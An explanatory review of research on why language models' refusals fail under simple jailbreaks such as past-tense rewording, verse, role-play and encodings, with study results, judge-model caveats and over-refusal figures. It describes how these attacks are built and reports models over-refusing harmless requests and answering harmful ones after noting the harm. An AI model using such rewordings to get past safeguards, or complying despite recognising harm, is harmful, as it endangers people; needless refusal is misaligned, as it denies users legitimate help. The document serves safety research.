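# Do language models refuse harmful requests because of their wording or their meaning? Evidence from simple jailbreaks

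## How refusal is trained, and three explanations of its failures

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini first learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. This gives them broad knowledge, some of which could help a person do harm, so developers train them further to decline certain requests. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users and researchers have kept finding ways to word a harmful request so that a model answers it. Some of these involve only a small change, such as a different tense, a fictional setting or a few lines of verse. Researchers disagree about why such changes work, and in particular about whether a model refuses a request because of its wording or its meaning.

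### Refusal training

Refusal training is the training, after the initial language learning, that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of a request $x$ and a desired answer $y$, and adjust the model to make each desired answer more probable. Formally, they minimise

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next piece of the answer, $y_t$, after the request and the answer so far. For a harmful request the desired answer is a refusal, often a stock apology followed by a reason. Ordinary requests with helpful answers make up the rest of the data, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

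A model can learn to refuse harmful requests from a small number of examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a version of the open model Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones, and it complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in a standard test. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that an even smaller share of refusals, about 5% of the training data, is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful requests.

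Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes the better answers more likely. In a common version, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *DeShortcut-Align*, what counts is how far an answer's reward $R_i$ lies above or below the average of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

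Training rewards the model for refusing harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), describes the traditional goal as a "refusal boundary", where the model either complies fully or refuses outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. The paper also shows that this boundary can be brittle. Given two requests for exactly the same information, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one and refused the other, which hinted a little more openly at harm. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however the user phrased the request. Results from models with the older training may therefore not carry over to newer ones.

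No training set can contain every phrasing of every harmful request. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, a model has to generalise from a few examples of each harmful behaviour. Models often do this successfully. For example, refusals learned in English largely carry over to other languages. It is harder to establish which pattern a model has learned from those examples.

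### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion put the attacker's task formally: for a harmful request $R$, find an input $P$ such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), R) = \text{YES}.$$

The judge here compares the answer with the original request $R$, not the reworded input $P$, because an answer that suits the new wording but gives the attacker nothing useful should not count as a successful attack. In most studies the judge is a language model, called a judge model, though some researchers label answers by hand or search them for typical refusal phrases.

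The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. More attempts can raise this rate considerably. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried a range of attacks on 32 harmful requests. The best single attack on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 84% of them, but the rate was 100% when they counted a success by any of 28 attacks.

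A success rate also needs a baseline, because models answer some harmful requests without any attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of those that included a jailbreak. The attacks therefore added about 7.6 percentage points on average.

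The automated judge in this benchmark also makes mistakes. On a set of answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. The second error rate must have been lower on the benchmark itself, because otherwise the measured rate of unsafe responses would have been at least 37.9%. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than typical ones. Maple and colleagues add that the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt at the task, and others require that the answer fulfil the harmful purpose. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same judge, criterion and number of attempts.

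A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test of over-refusal, contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones. The Llama model that Kim and Kim trained reliably refused harmful requests, but it fully answered only 39% of these harmless questions. For example, it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

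### Mismatched generalisation

The best-known early account of why jailbreaks work also comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is "competing objectives": a model learns to follow instructions and continue text fluently as well as to be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. The second is "mismatched generalisation". General training uses far larger and more varied data than safety training does, so a model can follow requests in forms that safety training never covered, but it has not learned to refuse them.

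Their clearest example compared 32 harmful requests in plain English with the same requests written in a text encoding. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests and 34% of the encoded ones, while Claude v1.3 answered 0% and 38%. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable, answering only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not read them. The percentages are imprecise because the sample is small (34% is eleven requests), but the difference between plain and encoded requests is large. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

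The account is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it and adds that safety training on limited data tends to overfit to the patterns in that data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion class past-tense rewording as the same kind of failure. The account predicts that refusal will fail on inputs unlike the safety data, but it does not explain what goes wrong inside the model. Wei and colleagues could observe only the outputs of commercial models, and they acknowledged that their support for the hypothesis was indirect.

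One of their observations suggests that Claude v1.3 had learned to refuse a role-play format itself. The model refused every harmful request in that format, which looks like a success for targeted training, but it also refused a harmless one.

### Surface features, shortcuts and some hard cases

A surface feature is a property of the text, such as a word, a tense or a layout, that can change without changing what is asked for or its likely use. In an example from Röttger and colleagues, a programmer asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The request would be the same with "stop" or "end". But in safety training data, "kill" may appear mostly in requests that should be refused. A model that learned to refuse whenever the word appeared would do well on that data but wrongly refuse the programmer's request.

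Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A trigger word is a shortcut in the form of a harmful-sounding word or phrase that makes refusal more likely, whatever the request means. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to this process, in which wording from harmful training requests becomes a cue for refusal.

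Liu and colleagues argue that training favours the cruder rule because surface features are easier to learn than intent. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the reward rose quickly over the first 40 steps, while the model's safety came to depend more on the chat format around the request. Between roughly steps 40 and 100, this dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which they read as a shift from format to trigger words. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and learning nearly stopped. The formula for $\hat{A}_i$ makes this plausible, because if every answer in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the average, the score is zero, and nothing pushes the model from a keyword rule towards a better one. They infer the shift to trigger words from training curves, and over-refusal might have risen for other reasons.

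Swapping "kill" and "stop" is an easy case because the meaning clearly stays the same, but a change of tense is harder to judge. "How do bakers make rye bread?" is a request for a recipe, while "How did medieval bakers make rye bread?" is a question about history, yet a detailed answer to the second might still let someone bake the loaf. Röttger and colleagues classify questions about historical events as harmless. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rewording requests in the future tense was less effective than rewording them in the past tense, and they offer two hypotheses. The training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or models may treat questions about the past as more benign. The first would mean there is a gap in what the model learned to refuse, while the second would mean the model is applying a partly sensible judgement about meaning too broadly.

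Rewriting a request as verse or fiction can also change what it asks for. Someone who asks about bread in rhyme might want a recipe or a poem, and figurative language can make it unclear which. A novelist may need a character to open a lock without needing instructions for opening one. But a story can contain a request whose answer would work just as well outside it. A successful rewording therefore does not show by itself that the model ignored the meaning. Researchers have to check that the answer still serves the original purpose.

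Putting a request in a new context seems to matter more than changing only its form. In tests by Maple and colleagues, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encodings, small changes to the text and direct instructions to ignore the rules. Part of that difference may have nothing to do with safety, since a model cannot answer a request it cannot decode.

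### Three explanations of a successful jailbreak

When a reworded request gets an answer that is actually harmful, one explanation is that the model bases refusal on surface features, and the new wording lacks the features that trigger it. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on 321 harmful requests that the small model Qwen3.5-4B refused at most 80% of the time. Inserting a single harm-related word at the start, middle or end of a request raised the refusal rate. The requests were already harmful, so the extra word should have made little difference to a model that judged them by meaning, although it may have made the harm easier to notice.

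Another possible explanation is that the model does not recognise the harm in the new wording. Harm recognition means that the model represents a request as harmful, either in its internal states or in its answers to direct questions. On this view, the model would refuse the request if it recognised its harmful purpose.

Another explanation is that the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared matched harmful and harmless requests with and without a fictional frame. When the frame turned a refusal into an answer, the model's internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but the difference had weakened by the point where the answer begins. The frames also contained the harmful request word for word, so a model that simply looked for trigger words should have refused it.

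The explanations make different predictions for the four combinations of harm and trigger words:

| Explanation | Harmful, with trigger words | Harmful, without trigger words | Harmless, with trigger words | Harmless, without trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal follows surface features (here, trigger words) | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| The model does not recognise harm in new wording | Refuses if the wording is familiar | Answers, and calls the request harmless when asked | Answers | Answers |
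| The model recognises harm but does not refuse | Refuses a plain request, may answer in a new setting | Answers, but calls the request harmful when asked | Answers | Answers |

The most direct way to test whether refusal follows wording is to give a model harmless requests that contain trigger words. Neither this test nor refusal rates alone can show whether a model that answers a harmful request has recognised the harm. Researchers need a separate measure for that, such as asking the model directly or reading its internal states. In this debate, "understanding" a request is best taken to mean only something testable: the model's refusals and judgements of harm change when the harm changes, and stay the same when only the wording changes.

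The explanations can also be true together. A model might detect harm largely by vocabulary, and so both classify the programmer's question as harmful and refuse it. Or it might recognise harm quite well while its refusals depend on wording. Refusal can depend on more than one factor. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and trigger words separately and found that both increased refusal, with harm having the larger effect.

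The answer may depend on the kind of jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's internal signals of harm and refusal under three attacks. A persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, a rewritten request suppressed the harm signal, and a request disguised as computer code suppressed both. In all three cases, signs of harm recognition reappeared while the model was writing its answer, though they were weaker for the disguised code. A model can therefore fail to detect the harm in a request but detect it in its own answer, after it has begun to comply.

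## Rewriting requests in the past tense or in verse

Changing the tense of a request is one of the smallest edits an attacker can make, yet in 2024 it was often enough to get a harmful answer from the leading models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion released their study of this in July 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Developers have since replaced the models it covers, so its success rates are out of date, but its controls still help to show which part of the rewording mattered. In November 2025, researchers in Rome reported a similar effect for verse. Rewriting a request in verse changes much more than its grammar, so it is harder to tell whether the meaning stayed the same.

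### The past-tense study of 2024

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories of harm. They used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rewrite each request as a question about the past, then sent the rewrite to the model they were testing. They tried each request up to 20 times, with a new rewrite each time, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer.

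Three judges assessed the answers. GPT-4 gave a score from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for answers that fully carried out the harmful request. Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, could label an answer unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details. The third judge was a simple rule that searched for typical refusal phrases. The table gives success rates in per cent. R2D2 is a research model trained to resist one kind of automatically generated attack. The two o1 models were OpenAI's first "reasoning" models.

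| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Past tense (phrase rule) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 32 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 61 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 73 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 68 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 70 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 80 | 42 |
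| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 73 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 79 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 77 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 82 | 56 |

On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% when GPT-4 judged the responses, but only to 65% when Llama-3 did. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was about half as high when Llama-3 was the judge instead of GPT-4. The effect is large with any of the judges, but the headline figure of 88% is the highest from the three judges.

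The success rate also depends on allowing 20 attempts per request. On the first attempt, the past tense succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, which is the fairer comparison with 1% for direct requests. If every request had the same 57% chance on each attempt, about 98% would have succeeded within five attempts. In fact, the rates often began to level off after about ten attempts, so some requests must have been much more resistant than others. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers as harmful would, over 20 independent attempts, count as successes about 18% of the requests that had never worked.

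Llama-3 8B was the most resistant model in the table. It ran with an additional instruction to be safe, and it refused 19% of a set of borderline but harmless requests, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of its resistance may therefore reflect a greater tendency to refuse anything that looked sensitive.

### Was it the tense?

Putting the requests in the past tense also turned many of them from instructions to produce something into questions about what people had done. To take a harmless example, "Write a recipe for rye bread" would become "How did people make rye bread?" A model might answer the second version more readily because it is a question, because it is about other people, or because it is about the past.

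The future-tense control helps here, since "How will people make rye bread?" shares everything with the past-tense version except the time. On GPT-4o the future tense still succeeded on 61% of requests, so much of the increase did not need the past tense at all. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded on 5%, against 53% for the past tense, so there the past tense accounted for nearly all of it. For Gemma-2 (59% against 74%) and R2D2 (94% against 98%) the choice of tense mattered even less than for GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5 Turbo (25% against 74%) was closer to Claude. (The paper's appendix prints the past-tense rewriting instruction where the future-tense one should be, apparently a copying error, so readers cannot check exactly how the control worked.)

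The past tense alone therefore doesn't fully explain why these rewrites jailbreak language models. Later work on image generators also suggests this. In *PAST2HARM*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) found that changing only the verbs worked much less well than a full historical framing. After reviewers checked whether the 100 rewrites kept the original intent, Mukhopadhyay revised 14 of them.

For most models, the past-tense attack succeeded almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more salient words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. That would fit the view that models refuse in response to particular words.

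Another possible reason is that requests about harassment or disinformation often ask for a finished piece of writing, such as a message or an article. A model asked how people wrote such things in the past may describe them instead of writing one, and a judge that compares the description with the original request should reject it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion made a similar observation. The attack worked less well on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem praising a particular event, and best on requests for general knowledge. Their breakdown by category cannot separate the two explanations, because the categories differ in both vocabulary and the kind of output requested.

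### Training a model to refuse past-tense requests

If models answer past-tense requests because their refusal training contained too few of them, adding some should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They then tested the model on the other 50 harmful requests. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

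When past-tense refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal (the share of harmless requests the model refused) rose from 3% to 6%. With a 5% share, the attack's success rate fell to 0%, but over-refusal rose to 22%. With 30%, the success rate was also 0%, and over-refusal reached 61%. Every mix had the same number of refusals, but the number of ordinary conversation examples fell from roughly 19,000 in the 2% mix to about 900 in the 30% mix. So over-refusal rose because the model saw fewer examples of requests it should answer.

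Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, repeated the experiment on four open models in September 2025 and got less encouraging results. Each cell in the table gives the past-tense attack's success rate and then the over-refusal rate, both in per cent. The two studies tested over-refusal differently, so over-refusal rates are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Before this training | 5% past-tense refusals | 30% past-tense refusals |
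|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74 / 3 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 61 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42 / 28.9 | 21 / 50.8 | 3 / 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 / 12.9 | 47 / 38.8 | 0 / 98.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38 / 70.5 | 0 / 89.0 | 0 / 94.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 28 / 43.5 | 21 / 57.9 | 8 / 91.8 |

On Qwen2.5, the 5% mix tripled over-refusal and hardly reduced the attack's success. The 30% mix stopped the attack, but the model also refused almost every request in a test made up of harmless ones. With the 5% mix, Gemma-2's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 72.2 to 43.1.

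GPT-3.5 Turbo did not simply memorise the 50 requests, because it went on to refuse 50 others. But a model that had learned to refuse any past-tense question on a sensitive topic would have done equally well, so it is unclear whether this training taught the models what past-tense requests mean or only gave them one more pattern to refuse. Researchers could test this by asking harmless questions about the past, such as how medieval bakers made bread or how the police caught a famous forger, and checking whether the models refuse these more often too. The over-refusal test can't settle the question because its requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense.

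The model became warier of sensitive topics in general, which one would not expect if it had learned to judge harm more accurately. The best evidence on the other side is the 2% mix, which cut the attack's success rate by two thirds and raised over-refusal by only three percentage points. With enough ordinary conversations, then, the model did learn to tell some harmful requests from harmless ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the balance further.

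They also hypothesize about why refusals carry over between languages but not between tenses. Models seem to represent the same idea in English and French in much the same way internally, so a refusal learned in one language also applies in the other. But past and present need distinct representations, because tense changes what a sentence means. They did not look inside any model to test this.

Park and colleagues compared cases where rewriting a request in the past tense turned a refusal into an answer with cases where the model refused both versions. They looked for attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another) that were active only in the first group. Switching these heads off reduced the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, while switching off random heads reduced it by only 1 or 2. A probe trained on one of the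 heads in Llama-3.1 distinguished past from present tense with 77% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Park and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm, but that detecting the past tense stops it from refusing. Their experiment supports the claim about tense, but it did not measure harm recognition. For that, they rely on earlier research which found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Switching off the heads also had only a modest effect. On Llama-3.1, the attack still succeeded on 29% of requests, down from 42%, so most of the past tense's effect comes from elsewhere in the model.

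### What the o1 models wrote before answering

OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trained them to consider its usage policies as they do so. This gave them little protection against requests rewritten in the past tense. The attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview when GPT-4 judged the responses, although the rate was 50% for both when Llama-3 was the judge.

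Users could see a summary of the model's reasoning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in successful attacks, the summary included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model often went on to answer because the question was about history, sometimes in more detail than it should have. In these cases at least, it is more likely that the model recognised the harm and answered anyway than that it failed to notice the harm.

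This evidence is limited because Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe the pattern without counting how often it occurred. A summary may also omit or misreport what led to the answer. Noting that a request "might" be harmful is also weaker than judging that it is. The model may have raised the possibility, considered the historical wording, and concluded that the question was acceptable. It would then have misjudged how harmful the request was, rather than failed to act on a correct judgement.

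The o1 models' answers were also less specific than those of earlier models, and many gave general information that would be of limited use to an attacker. For example, a model asked for an article might explain how such articles are written. Andriushchenko and Flammarion accept that some of these answers do not meet OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak, and they call for better ways to measure how useful an answer is.

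OpenAI had also placed a filter in front of the o1 models to block suspicious requests before they reached the model. The filter stopped 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. So this rewording also worked against a system whose only task was to spot harmful requests, and which didn't have to weigh refusing against being helpful.

### A new test in December 2025

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were all new at the time. They wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa, such as local kinds of fraud. They put each request into the present, past and future tenses, and into a more complicated form that combined several time frames. They wrote every version in both English and Hausa, which made 480 prompts, and sent each prompt once to every model.

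Across both languages, the models gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of present-tense requests, 84.4% of past-tense requests and 42.8% of future-tense requests. In English alone, the past tense raised the rate of unsafe answers from 38.3% to 83.3% for GPT-5.1, from 60.0% to 85.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 73.3% to 91.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Models evidently still had the past-tense weakness at the end of 2025. But these figures are hard to compare with those from 2024 because the present-tense rates were high. Many of the requests were about milder wrongs, such as cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters, and the models answered most of them without rewording. The rates may also be too low, since the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed 26 harmful answers and wrongly flagged only about ten safe ones in a sample of 270 that human experts also labelled.

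In 2024, future-tense rewrites succeeded more often than direct requests. In Said and Sani's newer test, they drew fewer unsafe answers than present-tense requests did. Differences in design probably explain much of this reversal. The 2024 rewrites also turned orders into questions and had 20 chances to succeed, whereas Said and Sani typically phrased their present-tense requests as questions already and tried each request only once.

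Said and Sani conclude that models treat history as harmless and speculation about the future as dangerous. The future-tense result may have a simpler explanation. A question about how people will do something in ten years invites speculation, which is less useful to someone who wants to do it now. A judge may therefore call the answer safe even though the model did not refuse.

The newest models in any of these tests of tense date from late 2025, so we can't infer from them how often models released during 2026 would fail.

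### The verse study of November 2025

Rewriting a request as a poem changes its vocabulary, word order, layout and tone at once. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects refusal in 25 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent each prompt once, with no follow-up.

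The study has two parts. For the first, the researchers wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian. Each described a scene in images and ended with one explicit instruction. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems, ranging from all 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to none for GPT-5 nano. News reports repeated the 62% figure most, but Bisconti and colleagues report no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so it is impossible to tell how much of it was due to the verse. They also call the poems their "top 20" in one table heading. If they selected the poems for how well they worked, the average would overstate the effect of verse in general.

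In the more informative second part of the study, the language model DeepSeek-R1 turned 1,200 harmful prose requests from the MLCommons benchmark into verse, and the researchers tested both versions. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse.

Developers differed widely around this average. For DeepSeek's models the rate rose from 9.90% in prose to 72.04% in verse, and for Google's from 8.86% to 65.76%. OpenAI's rose from 1.76% to 8.71% and Anthropic's from 2.11% to 5.24%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers in verse (0.60%) than in prose (2.27%), so "universal" in the paper's title is an exaggeration. According to the abstract, verse raised success up to 18 times, but only Qwen3 Max had a ratio that high, and the ratio of the averages is a little over five.

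In some model families, the smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 6.14% of the converted poems, GPT-5 mini to 3.73% and GPT-5 nano to 1.47%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to work out what a metaphor stands for, or may refuse when a prompt is unclear. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect poor comprehension rather than good judgement, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the encoded requests of 2023.

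### Did the poems ask for the same thing?

The argument that verse defeats refusal by style alone holds only if the poems kept the meaning of the original requests. Outsiders cannot check this for the 20 hand-written poems, because the researchers withheld them for safety reasons. They published a harmless stand-in, a poem about a baker's oven. It ends by asking how to make a layered cake, which in a real attack would stand for something harmful.

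Metaphor is a difficult case because it conceals the subject of a request as well as changing its style. If a poem disguises a harmful request as one about baking a cake, a model that replies with a cake recipe has done nothing wrong. To give a harmful answer, it must first work out what the cake stands for. A successful attack of this kind is therefore good evidence that the model understood what the user wanted, but the success rate doesn't show whether the model also represented the request as harmful.

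DeepSeek-R1 converted the 1,200 prompts into verse under instructions to keep the original intent and add nothing harmful. Bisconti and colleagues then checked that each poem still belonged to the same category of harm, and discarded fewer than 1%. However, a poem could pass this check and still ask for something different from the original prompt, because one category covers many different requests.

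The conversion may also have made some requests more harmful. For a follow-up study in 2026, the same laboratory used DeepSeek-R1 to convert the benchmark and, according to the published instructions, told it to disguise each request and make the poem seek practical guidance. If the 2025 instructions were similar, some poems may have asked for practical help where the prose original did not. A model could then have answered the prose version harmlessly and the verse version harmfully, and the 2025 study would have counted the difference as an effect of verse.

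The judging adds some uncertainty. Three language models voted on each answer, with instructions to mark it unsafe if it gave harmful instructions or merely engaged with a harmful request in a compliant way. An answer that complied with a poem's request without revealing anything useful could therefore have counted as unsafe. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and one had written the poems. People labelled 600 answers, about 1% of the total, and agreed well with the judges. Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound, but also note that judge models tend to call too many answers harmful.

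These caveats probably don't account for an increase of 35 percentage points on requests from a public benchmark, particularly since the same poems and judges produced increases of over 60 points for some models and almost none for others. They do mean that the increase measures the combined effect of verse, metaphor, softer vocabulary and perhaps a change in what is being requested.

### Which part of a poem matters?

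*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, December 2025) makes a similar criticism of the verse study. The study did not vary metre, rhyme, line breaks or figures of speech separately, so its results could be due to verse itself or just to unusual and complicated language. Queiroz suggests comparing verse with experimental prose, which breaks the normal rules of syntax without being poetry.

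Despite its title, the paper reports no experiments. It argues that nobody knows whether the effect holds in Portuguese, and outlines a way to test this with poems that differ systematically in syllable count, stress pattern and the way neighbouring vowels merge. Some of its criticisms are wrong. For instance, it says the verse study gives no results by model or by category of harm, but the study gives both.

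In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (May 2026), Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues in the Rome group tested one open model, Qwen3-14B. It gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of requests in prose and 46.92% in verse. They then removed poetic devices from the poems one at a time and added the same devices to the prose, using 30 pairs of requests for each test.

No single device was decisive. On average, adding or removing one changed the outcome in about 16% of cases. Taking rhyme out of the poems turned 5 of 30 harmful answers into refusals, and adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. In those seven cases, the researchers found that they had replaced alarming words with softer ones to make the lines rhyme, and that the rhyme itself was not responsible.

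They then moved the alarming words from the prose versions into the poems. This changed how the model responded, while swapping in fairly neutral words did not. Much of the reason this model refuses prose requests more reliably than verse therefore seems to be their vocabulary. This is the most direct support in the verse research for the view that refusal depends on surface features, although it comes from one fairly small model and a few dozen requests. The test also doesn't fully separate wording from meaning, since a plain word can make a request clearer as well as more alarming.

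The laboratory had earlier found that folk tales worked slightly better than poems as jailbreaks, which is further reason to doubt that verse is special. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that many small departures from ordinary prose add up, and that the loss of alarming words is an important part of the effect.

The researchers also examined the model's attention, that is, how much it draws on each part of the prompt as it writes. A probe trained on these patterns could tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, so the patterns clearly contain information about poetic form. A second probe, trained to predict whether the answer to a poem would be safe, was right only about 66% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "safe". The researchers infer that the model processes poetic form largely independently of detecting harm. However, every request in their data was harmful, so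 they had no harmless poems for comparison and could not test whether the model detected harm at all.

### The objection that the reworded questions are milder

Students, historians and novelists have good reasons to ask about past crimes. If people who ask about the past are less dangerous on average, the tense of a request is evidence about the likely use of the answer. A model that answers past-tense requests more readily would then be responding to more than surface wording.

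The results provide some support for this. The past tense usually worked better than the future tense, although both turned requests into questions about other people. The o1 models' reasoning summaries referred to the historical wording, and their answers were often too general to be much help. Said and Sani found that the most common type of unsafe answer presented usable information as history.

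The last example also shows the limit of the objection, since a historical question can be answered without giving details that someone could use today. In the 2024 study, even the stricter of the two model judges found specific harmful details in answers to 65% of the requests to GPT-4o. The objection can explain why a model did not refuse outright, but a model that accounted for how its answer might be used could have discussed the history without those details. The objection is probably strongest for the requests on which the two judges disagreed, which made up as much as a quarter of the total for GPT-4o.

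Attackers can also phrase their requests in the past tense. Even if most people who ask about the past are harmless, anyone who knows that a model is less strict with such questions can take advantage of it. The tense would be a reasonable clue to a person's purpose only if nobody had a reason to fake it.

The objection is weaker for verse. Few people with a legitimate need for dangerous instructions would have to ask for them in a poem, and the poems in the study ended with an explicit instruction. Their literal meaning was often innocent, though, and in those cases a model behaves badly only if it decodes the metaphor and answers the hidden question rather than the literal one.

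One way to avoid this problem is to judge the answer instead of the question, as in the training Yuan and colleagues described for GPT-5. If that training had worked perfectly, neither verse nor tense should have made a difference. GPT-5 did well on the converted poems in November 2025, with 6.14% unsafe answers, but that was more than five times its rate for prose. A month later, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to more than twice as many English requests in the past tense as in the present. The two tests used different requests and judges, so they do not show that tense is the more effective change, but in both, the wording of the question affected whether the answer was safe.

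## Simple changes compared with multi-step attacks

Rewriting a request in the past tense or in verse takes a single message and no technical skill. Other attacks take far more work. Some use a computer search to find a string of characters that weakens refusal, and others lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. Simple rewording sometimes does as well as these methods, but in most published comparisons the attacks also differ in the number of attempts, the judge that scored the answers or the way researchers chose the prompts.

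### The past tense against optimised suffixes

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared their past-tense rewrites with optimised suffixes, strings of characters that a search program adds to the end of a request. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the past-tense rewrites succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o. The suffixes succeeded on 1%, no better than the plain requests.

However, the researchers tested GPT-4o with suffixes that the search had tuned on Vicuna, an older open model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests, as did the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that developers fix known attacks while their models remain vulnerable to new ones. If so, the result on GPT-4o is due more to the age of the suffix attack than to its complexity.

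They claim only that their attack is "competitive" with a stronger earlier method, which used prompt templates with specific instructions. With 100 attempts per request, past-tense rewording matched that method's 100% success rate on GPT-4o for the same 50 requests, so this test cannot rank the two.

The results for R2D2 are more informative about refusal because its developers had trained it to resist this kind of suffix. Rewriting requests in the past tense still succeeded on 56% of them, as scored by the same judge, so that training gave little protection against a simpler attack.

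### How the number of attempts changes the result

If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

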